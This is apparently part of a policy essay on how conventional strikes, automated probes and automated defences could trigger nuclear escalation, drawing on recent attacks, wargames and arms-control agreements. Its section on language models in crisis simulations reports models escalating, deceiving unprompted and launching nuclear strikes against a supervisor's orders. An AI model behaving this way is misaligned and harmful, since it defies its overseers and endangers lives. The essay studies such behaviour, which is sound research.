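Russia keeps missile submarines and nuclear bombers on the same bases as conventional ships and aircraft. In the Russian chapter of *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov attribute this to cost and administrative convenience rather than to a plan to protect the conventional forces. Russian leaders have long feared that the United States could use precise conventional weapons to destroy their nuclear forces. The three think such an attack would probably fail, but fear of it could still lead Moscow to use a few nuclear weapons early in a war.

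They also find that Russian strategists pay little attention to unintended escalation, because they assume a decision to use nuclear weapons would be rational and deliberate. Acton finds this ironic, because leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely take fewer steps to prevent it and, in a war, are more inclined to see an ambiguous event as a deliberate threat.

### Attacks on nuclear-linked targets since 2024

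Three recent attacks show how nuclear-armed states have reacted to conventional strikes on or near their nuclear forces. None was a probe, and there is no public evidence that a learning system chose the targets.

On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked an early-warning site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and damaged at least one of its two radars. Liang (2024) reports that a second attack later that month reached a site at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-controlled territory, but did no visible damage to the radar. A Ukrainian intelligence source said that both radars were monitoring Ukrainian forces, but this is doubtful. Acton (2024) argues that the Armavir radar could see only a small part of the war zone and that the Orsk radar was too far away to help Russia there at all.

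The United States told Ukraine it was concerned. Russia's deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical response", and a former deputy prime minister suggested that Washington might have directed the attacks. Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use after an attack on nuclear command systems, but no nuclear response followed, and Acton had considered one unlikely. The greater worry was that Russia might expect more attacks on its radars and raise the alert level of its nuclear forces to deter them.

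On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in containers nearby. Ukrainian operatives launched the drones remotely through Russia's mobile phone network, according to Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and that independent analysts confirmed 22. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, estimates that the attack destroyed 11 strategic bombers.

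Seven months before Ukraine's drone attack on Russian nuclear bombers, Russia had broadened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. USCC's *The Kremlin's Nuclear Rhetoric Failed* quotes a clause about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border. Read literally, the clause could cover a large probing campaign. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* suggested that Russia might respond to the bomber attack with stronger nuclear signals. But Russia has not used nuclear weapons after that attack or any of Ukraine's many large drone raids since.

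Sceptics saw this as strong evidence. An Atlantic Council analysis concluded that people exaggerate the risk of conventional attacks leading to nuclear escalation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published the narrower argument that such attacks will not provoke a Russian nuclear response within a local conflict because Russian doctrine is aimed at the United States.

The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. Bombers make up only about 10% of Russia's long-range nuclear launchers, with 60 to 70 on the list that Missile Matters cites. Even if all 11 destroyed bombers came from that list, Russia lost less than 2% of its launchers, so it had no reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so its attack could have been the prelude to a nuclear strike only if the United States was behind it.

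The third attack was between two nuclear powers. On 10 May 2025, after several nights of drone exchanges, Indian missiles hit Pakistan's Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. The base is just over a mile from the organisation responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. An American official said that Pakistan's deepest fear was losing its nuclear command, and that Pakistan could have seen the strike as a warning that India could destroy that command (The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025)). Pakistani media reported that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied that it had met.

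Outlook India's *Pakistan PM's Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike* reports a claim by one of the prime minister's advisers that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos missile was nuclear. The adviser had an interest in making India look reckless. BASIC, a British research group, argues that such accounts exaggerate how fragile Pakistan's command system is. Western media reported bombs near Kirana Hills, a rumoured nuclear storage site, but India denied hitting it, according to The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026).

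The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* notes that neither India nor Pakistan signalled that it had raised its nuclear alert level. A Carnegie Endowment study (2026) also found that no crisis between the two countries since both acquired nuclear weapons had included signals truly meant to show preparation for nuclear use.

In one clear case, however, a government avoided sending a dangerous signal. *Pakistan's New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* (Faisal, Khan and Saadia, 2026) reports that Pakistan chose not to fire its Babur cruise missiles at Indian air bases. The Babur can carry a nuclear warhead, and the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons holds all Babur missiles, so preparing one for launch could have looked like preparation for nuclear war. Pakistan has since set up a separate force for conventional rockets.

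Strikes are an imperfect guide to probes. A strike does more harm than a probe, but the victim knows it was conventional once the warhead explodes. A probe near a nuclear headquarters does no damage, but the defender may spend days wondering what is coming next.

### Is "use it or lose it" a fallacy?

Kroenig and Massa argue that the theory of inadvertent escalation depends on the mistaken assumption that a state fearing for its nuclear weapons must use them or lose them. The state could instead negotiate, surrender, fight back with conventional weapons, move its missiles or threaten nuclear use without carrying out the threat. Launching first would usually be the worst choice, because a rival with surviving nuclear weapons could retaliate with the attack the state feared.

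Ellsberg's critical risk is the chance of being attacked above which a state does better to strike first than to wait. Suppose a state would lose 95 in a nuclear war if it struck first and 100 if its rival did. Its critical risk is then 95%. If it puts the chance of attack at 20%, striking first means a loss of 95, while waiting means an average loss of 20. If moving its missiles would halve the chance of attack but add tension equal to a loss of 2, the average loss would fall to 12. Even a badly frightened government would do better to protect its weapons than to fire them.

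This is a good argument against the idea that leaders would launch nuclear weapons as soon as a radar was threatened. It is weaker against Acton's theory, which also treats threats and moving missiles as more likely than immediate nuclear use. The disagreement is over what happens next. If the rival mistakes the moving missiles for preparation to attack, and the chance of war rises from 20% to 30%, the expected loss from moving them is 32, which is worse than waiting. A government can't know beforehand how its rival will interpret the move. Kroenig and Massa also accept that putting forces on alert could plausibly increase the risk of a nuclear accident.

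In a case of misinterpreted warning, the victim thinks that a nuclear attack is coming but does not fear losing its weapons, so the danger does not depend on "use it or lose it". Kroenig and Massa answer that no serious Western analyst would recommend a nuclear strike because a Russian bomber or Chinese missile might be carrying a nuclear warhead. They are probably right about a single bomber on patrol, but it is harder to be confident about a war in which early-warning satellites have started to fail.

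Their argument about time is more persuasive. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in six minutes. In that time, officers would have to identify it, reach their leaders, get a decision and launch. If they ran out of time and the bomber dropped conventional bombs, they would no longer have a reason to fire. The same applies to the missile that hit Nur Khan. Pakistan could hardly have ordered a nuclear launch in 45 seconds, so the lack of time may have prevented a mistake as well as increased fear. But officers can remain suspicious about an early-warning radar or a communication network for days, which gives them enough time to make a bad decision.

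Kroenig and Massa then cite past conflicts that did not lead to nuclear use. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons. India used nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces in 1999 and again in 2019. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombing wrecked Iraq's command system, and Iraq did not use its chemical weapons.

The record supports Kroenig and Massa's view that nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles don't automatically cause panic, but it can't show that the risk is negligible. If each of 30 similar incidents had carried a 1% risk of nuclear use, there would have been a 74% chance that none of them led to it. Kroenig and Massa also acknowledge that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers, or a case in which such aircraft or missiles could plausibly have disarmed a nuclear-armed opponent. Those are the conditions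 in which Posen, Talmadge and Acton expect the greatest danger. Most of the historical cases involved weapons that could carry nuclear warheads rather than attacks on nuclear command systems. The strikes on Russia's radars provide some evidence about such attacks, but only for a war in which the attacker had no nuclear weapons.

Kroenig and Massa suggest that entanglement may even prevent escalation, because a state will avoid attacking systems that its rival also uses for nuclear forces. Pakistan's decision to hold back its Babur missiles shows that leaders can be cautious about such links. But this caution depends on knowing where the links are, and Pakistan's commanders knew which organisation held the Babur. An automated system that chooses its next target by the strength of the last response cannot exercise this caution unless its designers have specified which targets to avoid.

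## When automated defences answer automated probes

A defender may also automate its replies. Each side's software would then react to the other's, and the exchange could go through several rounds before either government knew about it. Whether it died out or grew would depend on how strongly each side responded to the other.

### A model of action and reply

Suppose a defender answers each probe with an action b times as large, and the prober answers that action with a new probe a times as large. Each full round multiplies the size of the probing by a × b, so after n rounds it reaches

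xₙ = x₀ × (ab)ⁿ,

where x₀ is the size of the first probe.

If a is 1.5 and b is 0.6, their product is 0.9, and after ten rounds the probes are about a third of their original size. If b is 0.8, the product is 1.2, and after ten rounds the probes are about six times their original size. The defender replies with less than it received in both cases, so it could sincerely call itself restrained even in the second, where the exchange grows.

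Two booksellers' pricing programs unintentionally behaved like this model on Amazon, a case Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. The programs reacted to each other's prices and drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million in April 2011. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, which raised it tenfold roughly every ten rounds. Each rule looked harmless alone, but together they kept raising the price until one of the sellers stepped in.

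Misreading can turn a fading exchange into a growing one. If the product of the two sides' multiples is 0.9 and each side overestimates the other's actions by 10%, the product becomes 0.9 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.09. In May 2025 India thought it was matching Pakistan's drone raids, while many Pakistanis thought India's reply was much larger. One side can stop the growth alone. If the prober's multiple is 1.5, the defender only has to keep its own below 0.67 to hold the product below 1.

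Speed determines how long people have to change a or b, though it does not appear in the formula. Ten rounds at a product of 1.2 multiply the first action sixfold whether each round takes a day or a second. With daily rounds, leaders have more than a week to notice the trend and order restraint, but with ten-second rounds they have less than two minutes.

The model leaves out most of what makes real crises hard to predict. It puts drones, jamming and missile strikes on a single scale of size, although a government may ignore the loss of a hundred drones and react violently to the death of one pilot. It has no ammunition limits or element of chance. It also assumes that a smaller action always draws a smaller reply. Burgess Laird questions that assumption in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If one side eases off to make room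 for talks, the other side's weapons might attack during the lull if they are programmed to exploit every opening.

### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, fears a "flash war", named after the flash crashes of financial markets, in which automated forces escalate faster than people can intervene. Regulators have installed circuit breakers that stop trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but Scharre argued in an essay on the website of CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, that battlefields have none. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on global risks, Scharre added that competition pushes each side to go faster to keep up.

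Altmann and Sauer describe how such a war might start. Two rivals in a severe crisis have swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. It then misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, or a sudden turn as the start of an attack, and fires, and the other swarm fires back. The two states could not have tested this encounter beforehand, because neither had access to the other's software.

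The argument is strongest for jamming and cyber operations, where a reply can arrive almost at once, and for swarms already within range of each other. Elsewhere, distance slows the exchange. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres, and a missile travelling at a kilometre a second takes 30 seconds. Each side's supply of weapons also limits how long the exchange can last.

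The danger also depends on what the defence fires at. If it only shoots down drones over its own territory, the prober loses some drones and its software has little to retaliate against. The loop becomes dangerous when the defence automatically strikes back at the launch site or the aircraft that fired. Altmann and Sauer note that some systems can already target the source of incoming fire. People can create much the same danger by deciding on a reply in advance, as the United States did for its SR-71 flight near North Korea in October 1981.

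### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A fund manager had started a program to sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts at first and then began selling them. Soon they were trading contracts back and forth among themselves. These trades added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

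This feedback loop may not have been self-sustaining. If each contract the program sold led to k contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would then sell another 0.09 × k contracts. The loop would grow by itself only if k was above 11.

Ordinary selling was heavy as well. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. longer-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts, 35,000 of them from the fund's program, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous days, although most American financial advisers surveyed that June blamed computers and high-frequency trading. Their methods became dangerous only when someone else placed a large order in a nervous market.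 Similarly, a defence that has safely handled routine probes for years could fail in a crisis without any change to its software.

At 2.45 p.m. and 28 seconds, the exchange's software paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The fund's program went on selling until 2.51, but prices steadied and then rose because the pause had changed how everyone else responded to the program.

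Altmann and Sauer write that circuit breakers set up by the authorities stopped the crash, but the market-wide breakers never triggered, because their lowest threshold was a 10% fall. Regulators later lowered that threshold to 7%, with a 15-minute halt, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The five-second pause covered only one product, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

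A financial exchange can pause all trading at once because every order passes through it, and it can cancel obviously mistaken trades afterwards. Rival armed forces have no such body between them, and nobody can undo a missile strike. A state could build a pause into its own weapons, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed. But if only one side pauses, it may be hit while it waits, which gives its commanders a reason to set the threshold for pausing high or switch the pause off.

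### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automated air defence has already killed people by mistake. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

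Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one flight in 20,000. But they engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of their eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, software that misclassifies one flight in 4,000 as a missile will produce about as many false targets as real ones. A defence monitoring a peacetime border has the same problem, because almost everything on its radar is harmless.

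Having people at the controls did not prevent the deaths. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats the shootdowns as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over better evidence. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to report and following its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

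A third incident came closer to an exchange between two sides. On 24 March the warning equipment in an American F-16 indicated that a missile radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot, with seconds to decide, fired at the radar, which belonged to a friendly Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. One automatic system had treated the aircraft as a possible target, and another had reported this as a threat. The incident went no further because both sides belonged to the same force and could find out what had happened. Two rivals in a crisis would have neither advantage. However, these incidents took place in a war, when crews were expecting missiles, so they are a poor guide to how often such mistakes would happen in peacetime.

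### RAND's game of thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all have large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, gives a move-by-move account of the game.

The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from an AI system that advised its commanders, but this had little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China next followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.

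China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down the uncrewed ones. The allies replied by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first loss of life in the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

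RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, however, the turning points had more to do with misunderstanding and with China's willingness to attack uncrewed targets. Sinking the submarine did not require a decision at machine speed. Experiments suggest that governments tolerate losing a drone better than losing a crew, but here the attacks on uncrewed targets led step by step to an attack on a crewed one.

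RAND also compared ways of combining people and machines. It judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and losing a machine is easier to accept. The worst combination is the reverse, with machines deciding and people exposed to the consequences. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. The drawback of the allies' caution was that it left China to decide when to escalate.

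A single game cannot show how likely any of this is. Different players might have ignored the destroyer or spared the submarine. No real autonomous weapons took part, so the game is better evidence of how people expect such weapons to behave than of how they would actually behave.

### When a rival's AI is unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled experiment from early 2023. In two exercises, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The organisers divided the players at random into two groups. Both received the same briefing, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government.

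In the first round, each player chose three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses, which CSIS ranked from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base belonging to Green's ally, killing four Green advisers. In the third round, Purple attacked targets across the region with conventional weapons, including Green's early-warning radars.

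| Result | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| First-round choices at level 1, the mildest | 10 | 4 |
| First-round choices at level 3 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Response to the attacks of the third round | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how escalatory their first-round choices were or how they rated the risk of nuclear war. CSIS takes this as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory, but the sample was too small to rule out a large effect. If the true shares favouring a harsher response were 40% in one group and 70% in the other, a test with 14 or 15 players in each group would miss the difference more than half the time.

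CSIS interprets the level 3 choices as attempts to test Purple's abilities and resolve. On that reading, players who knew less about the rival's AI probed more. They also hit back harder in the third round, a statistically significant difference. CSIS suggests that testing a rival to reduce uncertainty about its algorithms could itself cause inadvertent escalation. A state that keeps its automated defences secret may therefore attract more of the probing it wants to prevent. This is plausible, but each player made several choices, so the 23 choices are weaker evidence than independent choices by 23 people would be.

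The experiment could not test the feedback model. CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate in every round whatever the players did, so the experiment could not show whether restraint would have calmed it. Some players worried that attacking Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and make their advice worse, a possibility the model leaves out.

### Language models in charge of a crisis

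*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises an early experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models make decisions for imaginary nations. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, while another model described the consequences. The options ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five showed a statistically significant tendency to escalate at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are several generations old, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later ones, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk. In simulations, the later models took catastrophic actions and practised deception without being told to, and launched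 nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Kenneth Payne reported in 2026 that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. League and Dawson expected a similar result when they ran their own game at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long and bitter border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals, and the crisis ended with nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis again ended without war, this time with no demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

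League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but that is enough to show that nuclear use was less likely in their first two games than in Payne's. If nuclear use had a 95% chance in every run, the chance of even two runs in a row without it would be 1 in 400. The cause of the difference is much less clear. Payne specified the players' goals and gave them a menu of moves, whereas League and Dawson at first did neither. Listing a nuclear strike on the menu may make players more likely to choose it. Other analysts blame training data full of writing about deterrence and nuclear strategy. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the effects of goals and menus.

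Their third version may be the most realistic, because governments that ask software for advice will usually state their goals. A goal such as settling the dispute on favourable terms sounds ordinary in a planning document. Unless the government also states what it wants to avoid, the software may treat escalation as acceptable if it serves that goal, much as a probing system rewarded only for information may ignore the alarm it causes.

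Repeating a game a thousand times with the same model shows precisely how that model tends to play, but not whether another model or a person would play the same way. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation, which more runs would not correct. In a set of Napoleonic games, League and Dawson found that France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A model advising on a new crisis could likewise follow the pattern of an old one.

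### Which function each study tested

A machine can carry out probes, run a defence or advise leaders, and evidence about one function may not apply to another. For example, we cannot use a language model's threats of nuclear war in a text game to estimate how often a radar will mistake an airliner for a missile.

| Evidence | Machine's function | Who or what made the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot incidents, 2003 | Defending | Real crews and automatic software |
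| RAND | Defending and advising | People, with imagined machines |
| CSIS | Mainly advising the rival's leaders | People, against a scripted rival |
| Rivera and colleagues; Payne; League and Dawson | Acting as leaders | Language models |
| Xu and colleagues | Acting under a supervisor's orders | Language models |

None of these cases involved a system that chooses its own probes facing a defence that replies automatically. The radar and jamming simulations described earlier come closer, but in those one side usually learned while the other followed fixed rules. Researchers could connect two adaptive programs in a simulation and measure whether their replies to each other become stronger or weaker. However, the result would apply only to those two programs, and a state cannot expect its rival to share the program it actually uses.

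### Horowitz's case against blaming speed

Horowitz argues that psychology and organisational habits will shape the danger more than the technology will. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. The flash war argument depends on them fielding software that takes this control away. Horowitz argues that some might, depending on how safe they feel. A nuclear power that is confident it could retaliate after a first strike has little reason to take risks with automation, but one that fears losing its weapons, as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan might, has more.

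Speed can even help, because software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to check the warning. The extra time helps only if officers know when to doubt the software, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a malfunction.

In Horowitz's account, people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first and overlook its errors. After accidents they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations eventually match what it can do. The most dangerous time is when enthusiasm is high enough for armed forces to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with only a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence, which suggests that training operators could reduce the danger without slowing the machines.

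Horowitz concedes that there is almost no direct evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces. The case also fits nuclear forces better than ordinary air defence, where caution can do more harm. Suppose 300 drones arrive in half an hour, or one every six seconds. A single operator who needs 30 seconds for each decision will soon fall behind, but five operators working in parallel could keep up. A commander could also approve fire against the whole raid and decide separately whether to strike the launch sites. The defender can therefore respond quickly without automating everything, but extra operators cost money, and a state may not have trained enough of them when the raid comes.

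Horowitz accepts that the fear of speed can be dangerous by itself. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may let local commanders use nuclear weapons without further orders, or plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. People would make both choices long before any machine fired. Designers and commanders also set the multiples in the feedback model in advance. Once the exchange begins, its speed determines whether they have time to change those multiples.

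A government may speed up its defences because it expects its rival to do so, even if both would prefer to leave decisions to kill with people. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except where events moved faster than people could react. Altmann and Sauer quote him as adding that the country might have to reconsider if a rival was more willing to hand such decisions to machines.

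## Agreements and limits that could reduce the risk

Governments have agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Some of those rules make it less dangerous for governments to probe each other's defences, though they have never agreed to stop probing. Researchers have since proposed similar rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems, but no published agreement between rivals limits automated probing.

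### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft from both navies made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. The agreement dealt only with conduct, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that it did not affect the size or weapons of either fleet.

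The agreement's most important clause for probing bans simulated attacks. In *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, Raynova (2016) explains that ships may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and aircraft may not carry out mock attacks on ships or aircraft. This rules out some of the most provocative probes, since a mock attack is a good way to make a crew switch on its weapon radars. But the agreement allows a surveillance ship to follow a fleet, as long as it keeps far enough away to avoid a collision and does not embarrass or endanger the ships it is watching.

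The agreement also requires ships to signal what they are doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009) gives examples of the coded signals. "UY2" means that a ship is preparing for missile exercises, and "ZL3" means that it has received a signal but not understood it. A captain can use the signals to explain an alarming movement so that the other side does not have to guess its purpose. Each navy also gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

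Finally, the two navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they kept these meetings out of the news. At one, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The reviews continued in the early 1980s, when the two countries had suspended their other military contacts. The main interruption was a six-month delay in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

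Incidents seem to have become less common after the agreement. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and in a 2008 instruction the Navy credited the agreement with greatly reducing friction. The Navy has a stake in the agreement's success, and better relations in the 1970s would probably have reduced incidents anyway. But by 1985 the improvement had lasted through several years of poor relations, which makes Lehman's remark more persuasive.

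The agreement did not stop every incident. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. In 1981 US Navy fighters practised attacking Soviet reconnaissance aircraft, which also appears to have broken the ban on simulated attacks. The agreement did not cover the mock bombing run over Zeleny in 1983, because the target was an island.

Two gaps in the U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement matter more today. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that the agreement set no rules for encounters between submarines, at American insistence. It therefore offered little help with the collisions in the Barents Sea in 1992 and 1993. The agreement also defines an aircraft as a manned military craft, so its rules don't restrict a drone sent to mimic an attack or protect a drone from a fighter that flies too close, as happened to the American MQ-9 over the Black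 Sea in 2023.

The Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) between the United States and Russia was still in force at the end of 2023. The two navies held their annual review in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). High-level military communication between the countries stopped later that year. In February 2026 they agreed to restore it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026).

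### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that covered land and air forces as well as navies. Its text, published by the United Nations as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), defines aircraft as any military aircraft, which would include drones. It applies only in peacetime and names four dangerous activities: entering the other side's territory by accident, using lasers that could cause harm, hampering the other side's forces in a "special caution area", and interfering with command networks.

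The clause on territory sets out what to do when forces cross a border by mistake or because of an emergency. Both sides try to make radio contact on agreed frequencies. The intruder then leaves or goes to a place the other side chooses, where that side must look after the crew and help with repairs. This would suit a lost pilot, but a stray drone has no crew to answer the radio. The procedures also don't apply to a deliberate probe.

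A special caution area is a region that both governments have designated because their forces operate close together there. Commanders in the area, from the heads of task forces down to the captains of individual ships and aircraft, must stay in contact with each other. Either government can refuse a proposed area or withdraw from an existing one. The arrangement would help a commander ask about an odd movement within minutes, but it doesn't ban reconnaissance.

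The clause on command networks gives only narrow protection against hackers. It covers actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the signals that control forces, and only if this could injure people or damage equipment. An intruder who copies files without disrupting anything does not break the rule. If one side complains, the other must stop the interference once it establishes that its own forces are responsible, so the accused side investigates itself. This works for accidental jamming but not for an operation that the accused government wants to hide.

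It is hard to tell whether the 1989 agreement reduced incidents, because it took effect in January 1990, less than two years before the Soviet Union collapsed, and dangerous encounters would have become rarer in those years anyway. The US Navy was still issuing instructions under it in 2008. Either government can leave with six months' notice, and neither is publicly known to have given it.

### The US–China rules of 2014

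In November 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on encounters between ships, and in September 2015 they added rules for aircraft. The preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) builds on existing collision regulations and on a signalling code that Pacific navies had endorsed in April 2014. Like the 1972 agreement, the memorandum discourages simulated attacks, including aiming a weapon-guiding radar at the other side.

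The rules for aircraft are weaker. The Lowy Institute explains that pilots should state their identity and intended manoeuvres. But The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out that pilots need to follow the rules only "when compatible with mission requirements". If a pilot's mission is to drive away a reconnaissance aircraft, flying dangerously close may be part of the mission.

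Kraska and Pedrozo, in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, add that the rules encourage pilots to talk but say they have no obligation to do so. They also argue that the text weakens binding law by restating it with "should" instead of "shall". They may be right about the law, but stronger wording alone would probably have changed little, since the binding rules had not prevented a collision near Hainan in 2001 that killed a Chinese pilot.

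In 2015 American officials credited the new agreements with helping to prevent further incidents as severe as two in 2013 and 2014, Marine Link reported. But the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* reports that the United States recorded more than 180 coercive and risky intercepts of its aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more in two years than in the previous decade. That is at least a fivefold rise in the annual rate while the rules were in force. American officials saw a decrease in early 2024, after the two presidents agreed to resume military talks. These changes seem to have followed political relations much more closely than the text of the rules.

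The article for the U.S. Naval Institute suggests why the Soviet agreement worked better. Incidents with China quickly become public, which makes it harder for an admiral to admit a mistake. Beijing has also repeatedly broken off military talks, usually over Taiwan. Above all, the United States wants its crews to operate safely in international waters near China, whereas China also wants them to leave. Any agreement on probing would face a similar problem, because rules of conduct work best when each side accepts the other's presence, and a state whose radars are being tested usually objects to the flight itself.

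The talks are active again, and officers from both countries met in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety* reports that they reviewed how the two sides had applied the 2014 rules since their previous meeting. Baird Maritime's *China and US hold "candid" military safety talks in Hawaii* notes that the session followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi earlier that month.

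### Official commitments on military AI

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which nearly 60 states have endorsed. The endorsing states agreed that senior officials should oversee high-risk uses, that systems should be properly tested, and that states should be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. These steps would help more with a probing drone that malfunctioned than with one that worked as intended but frightened its target. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

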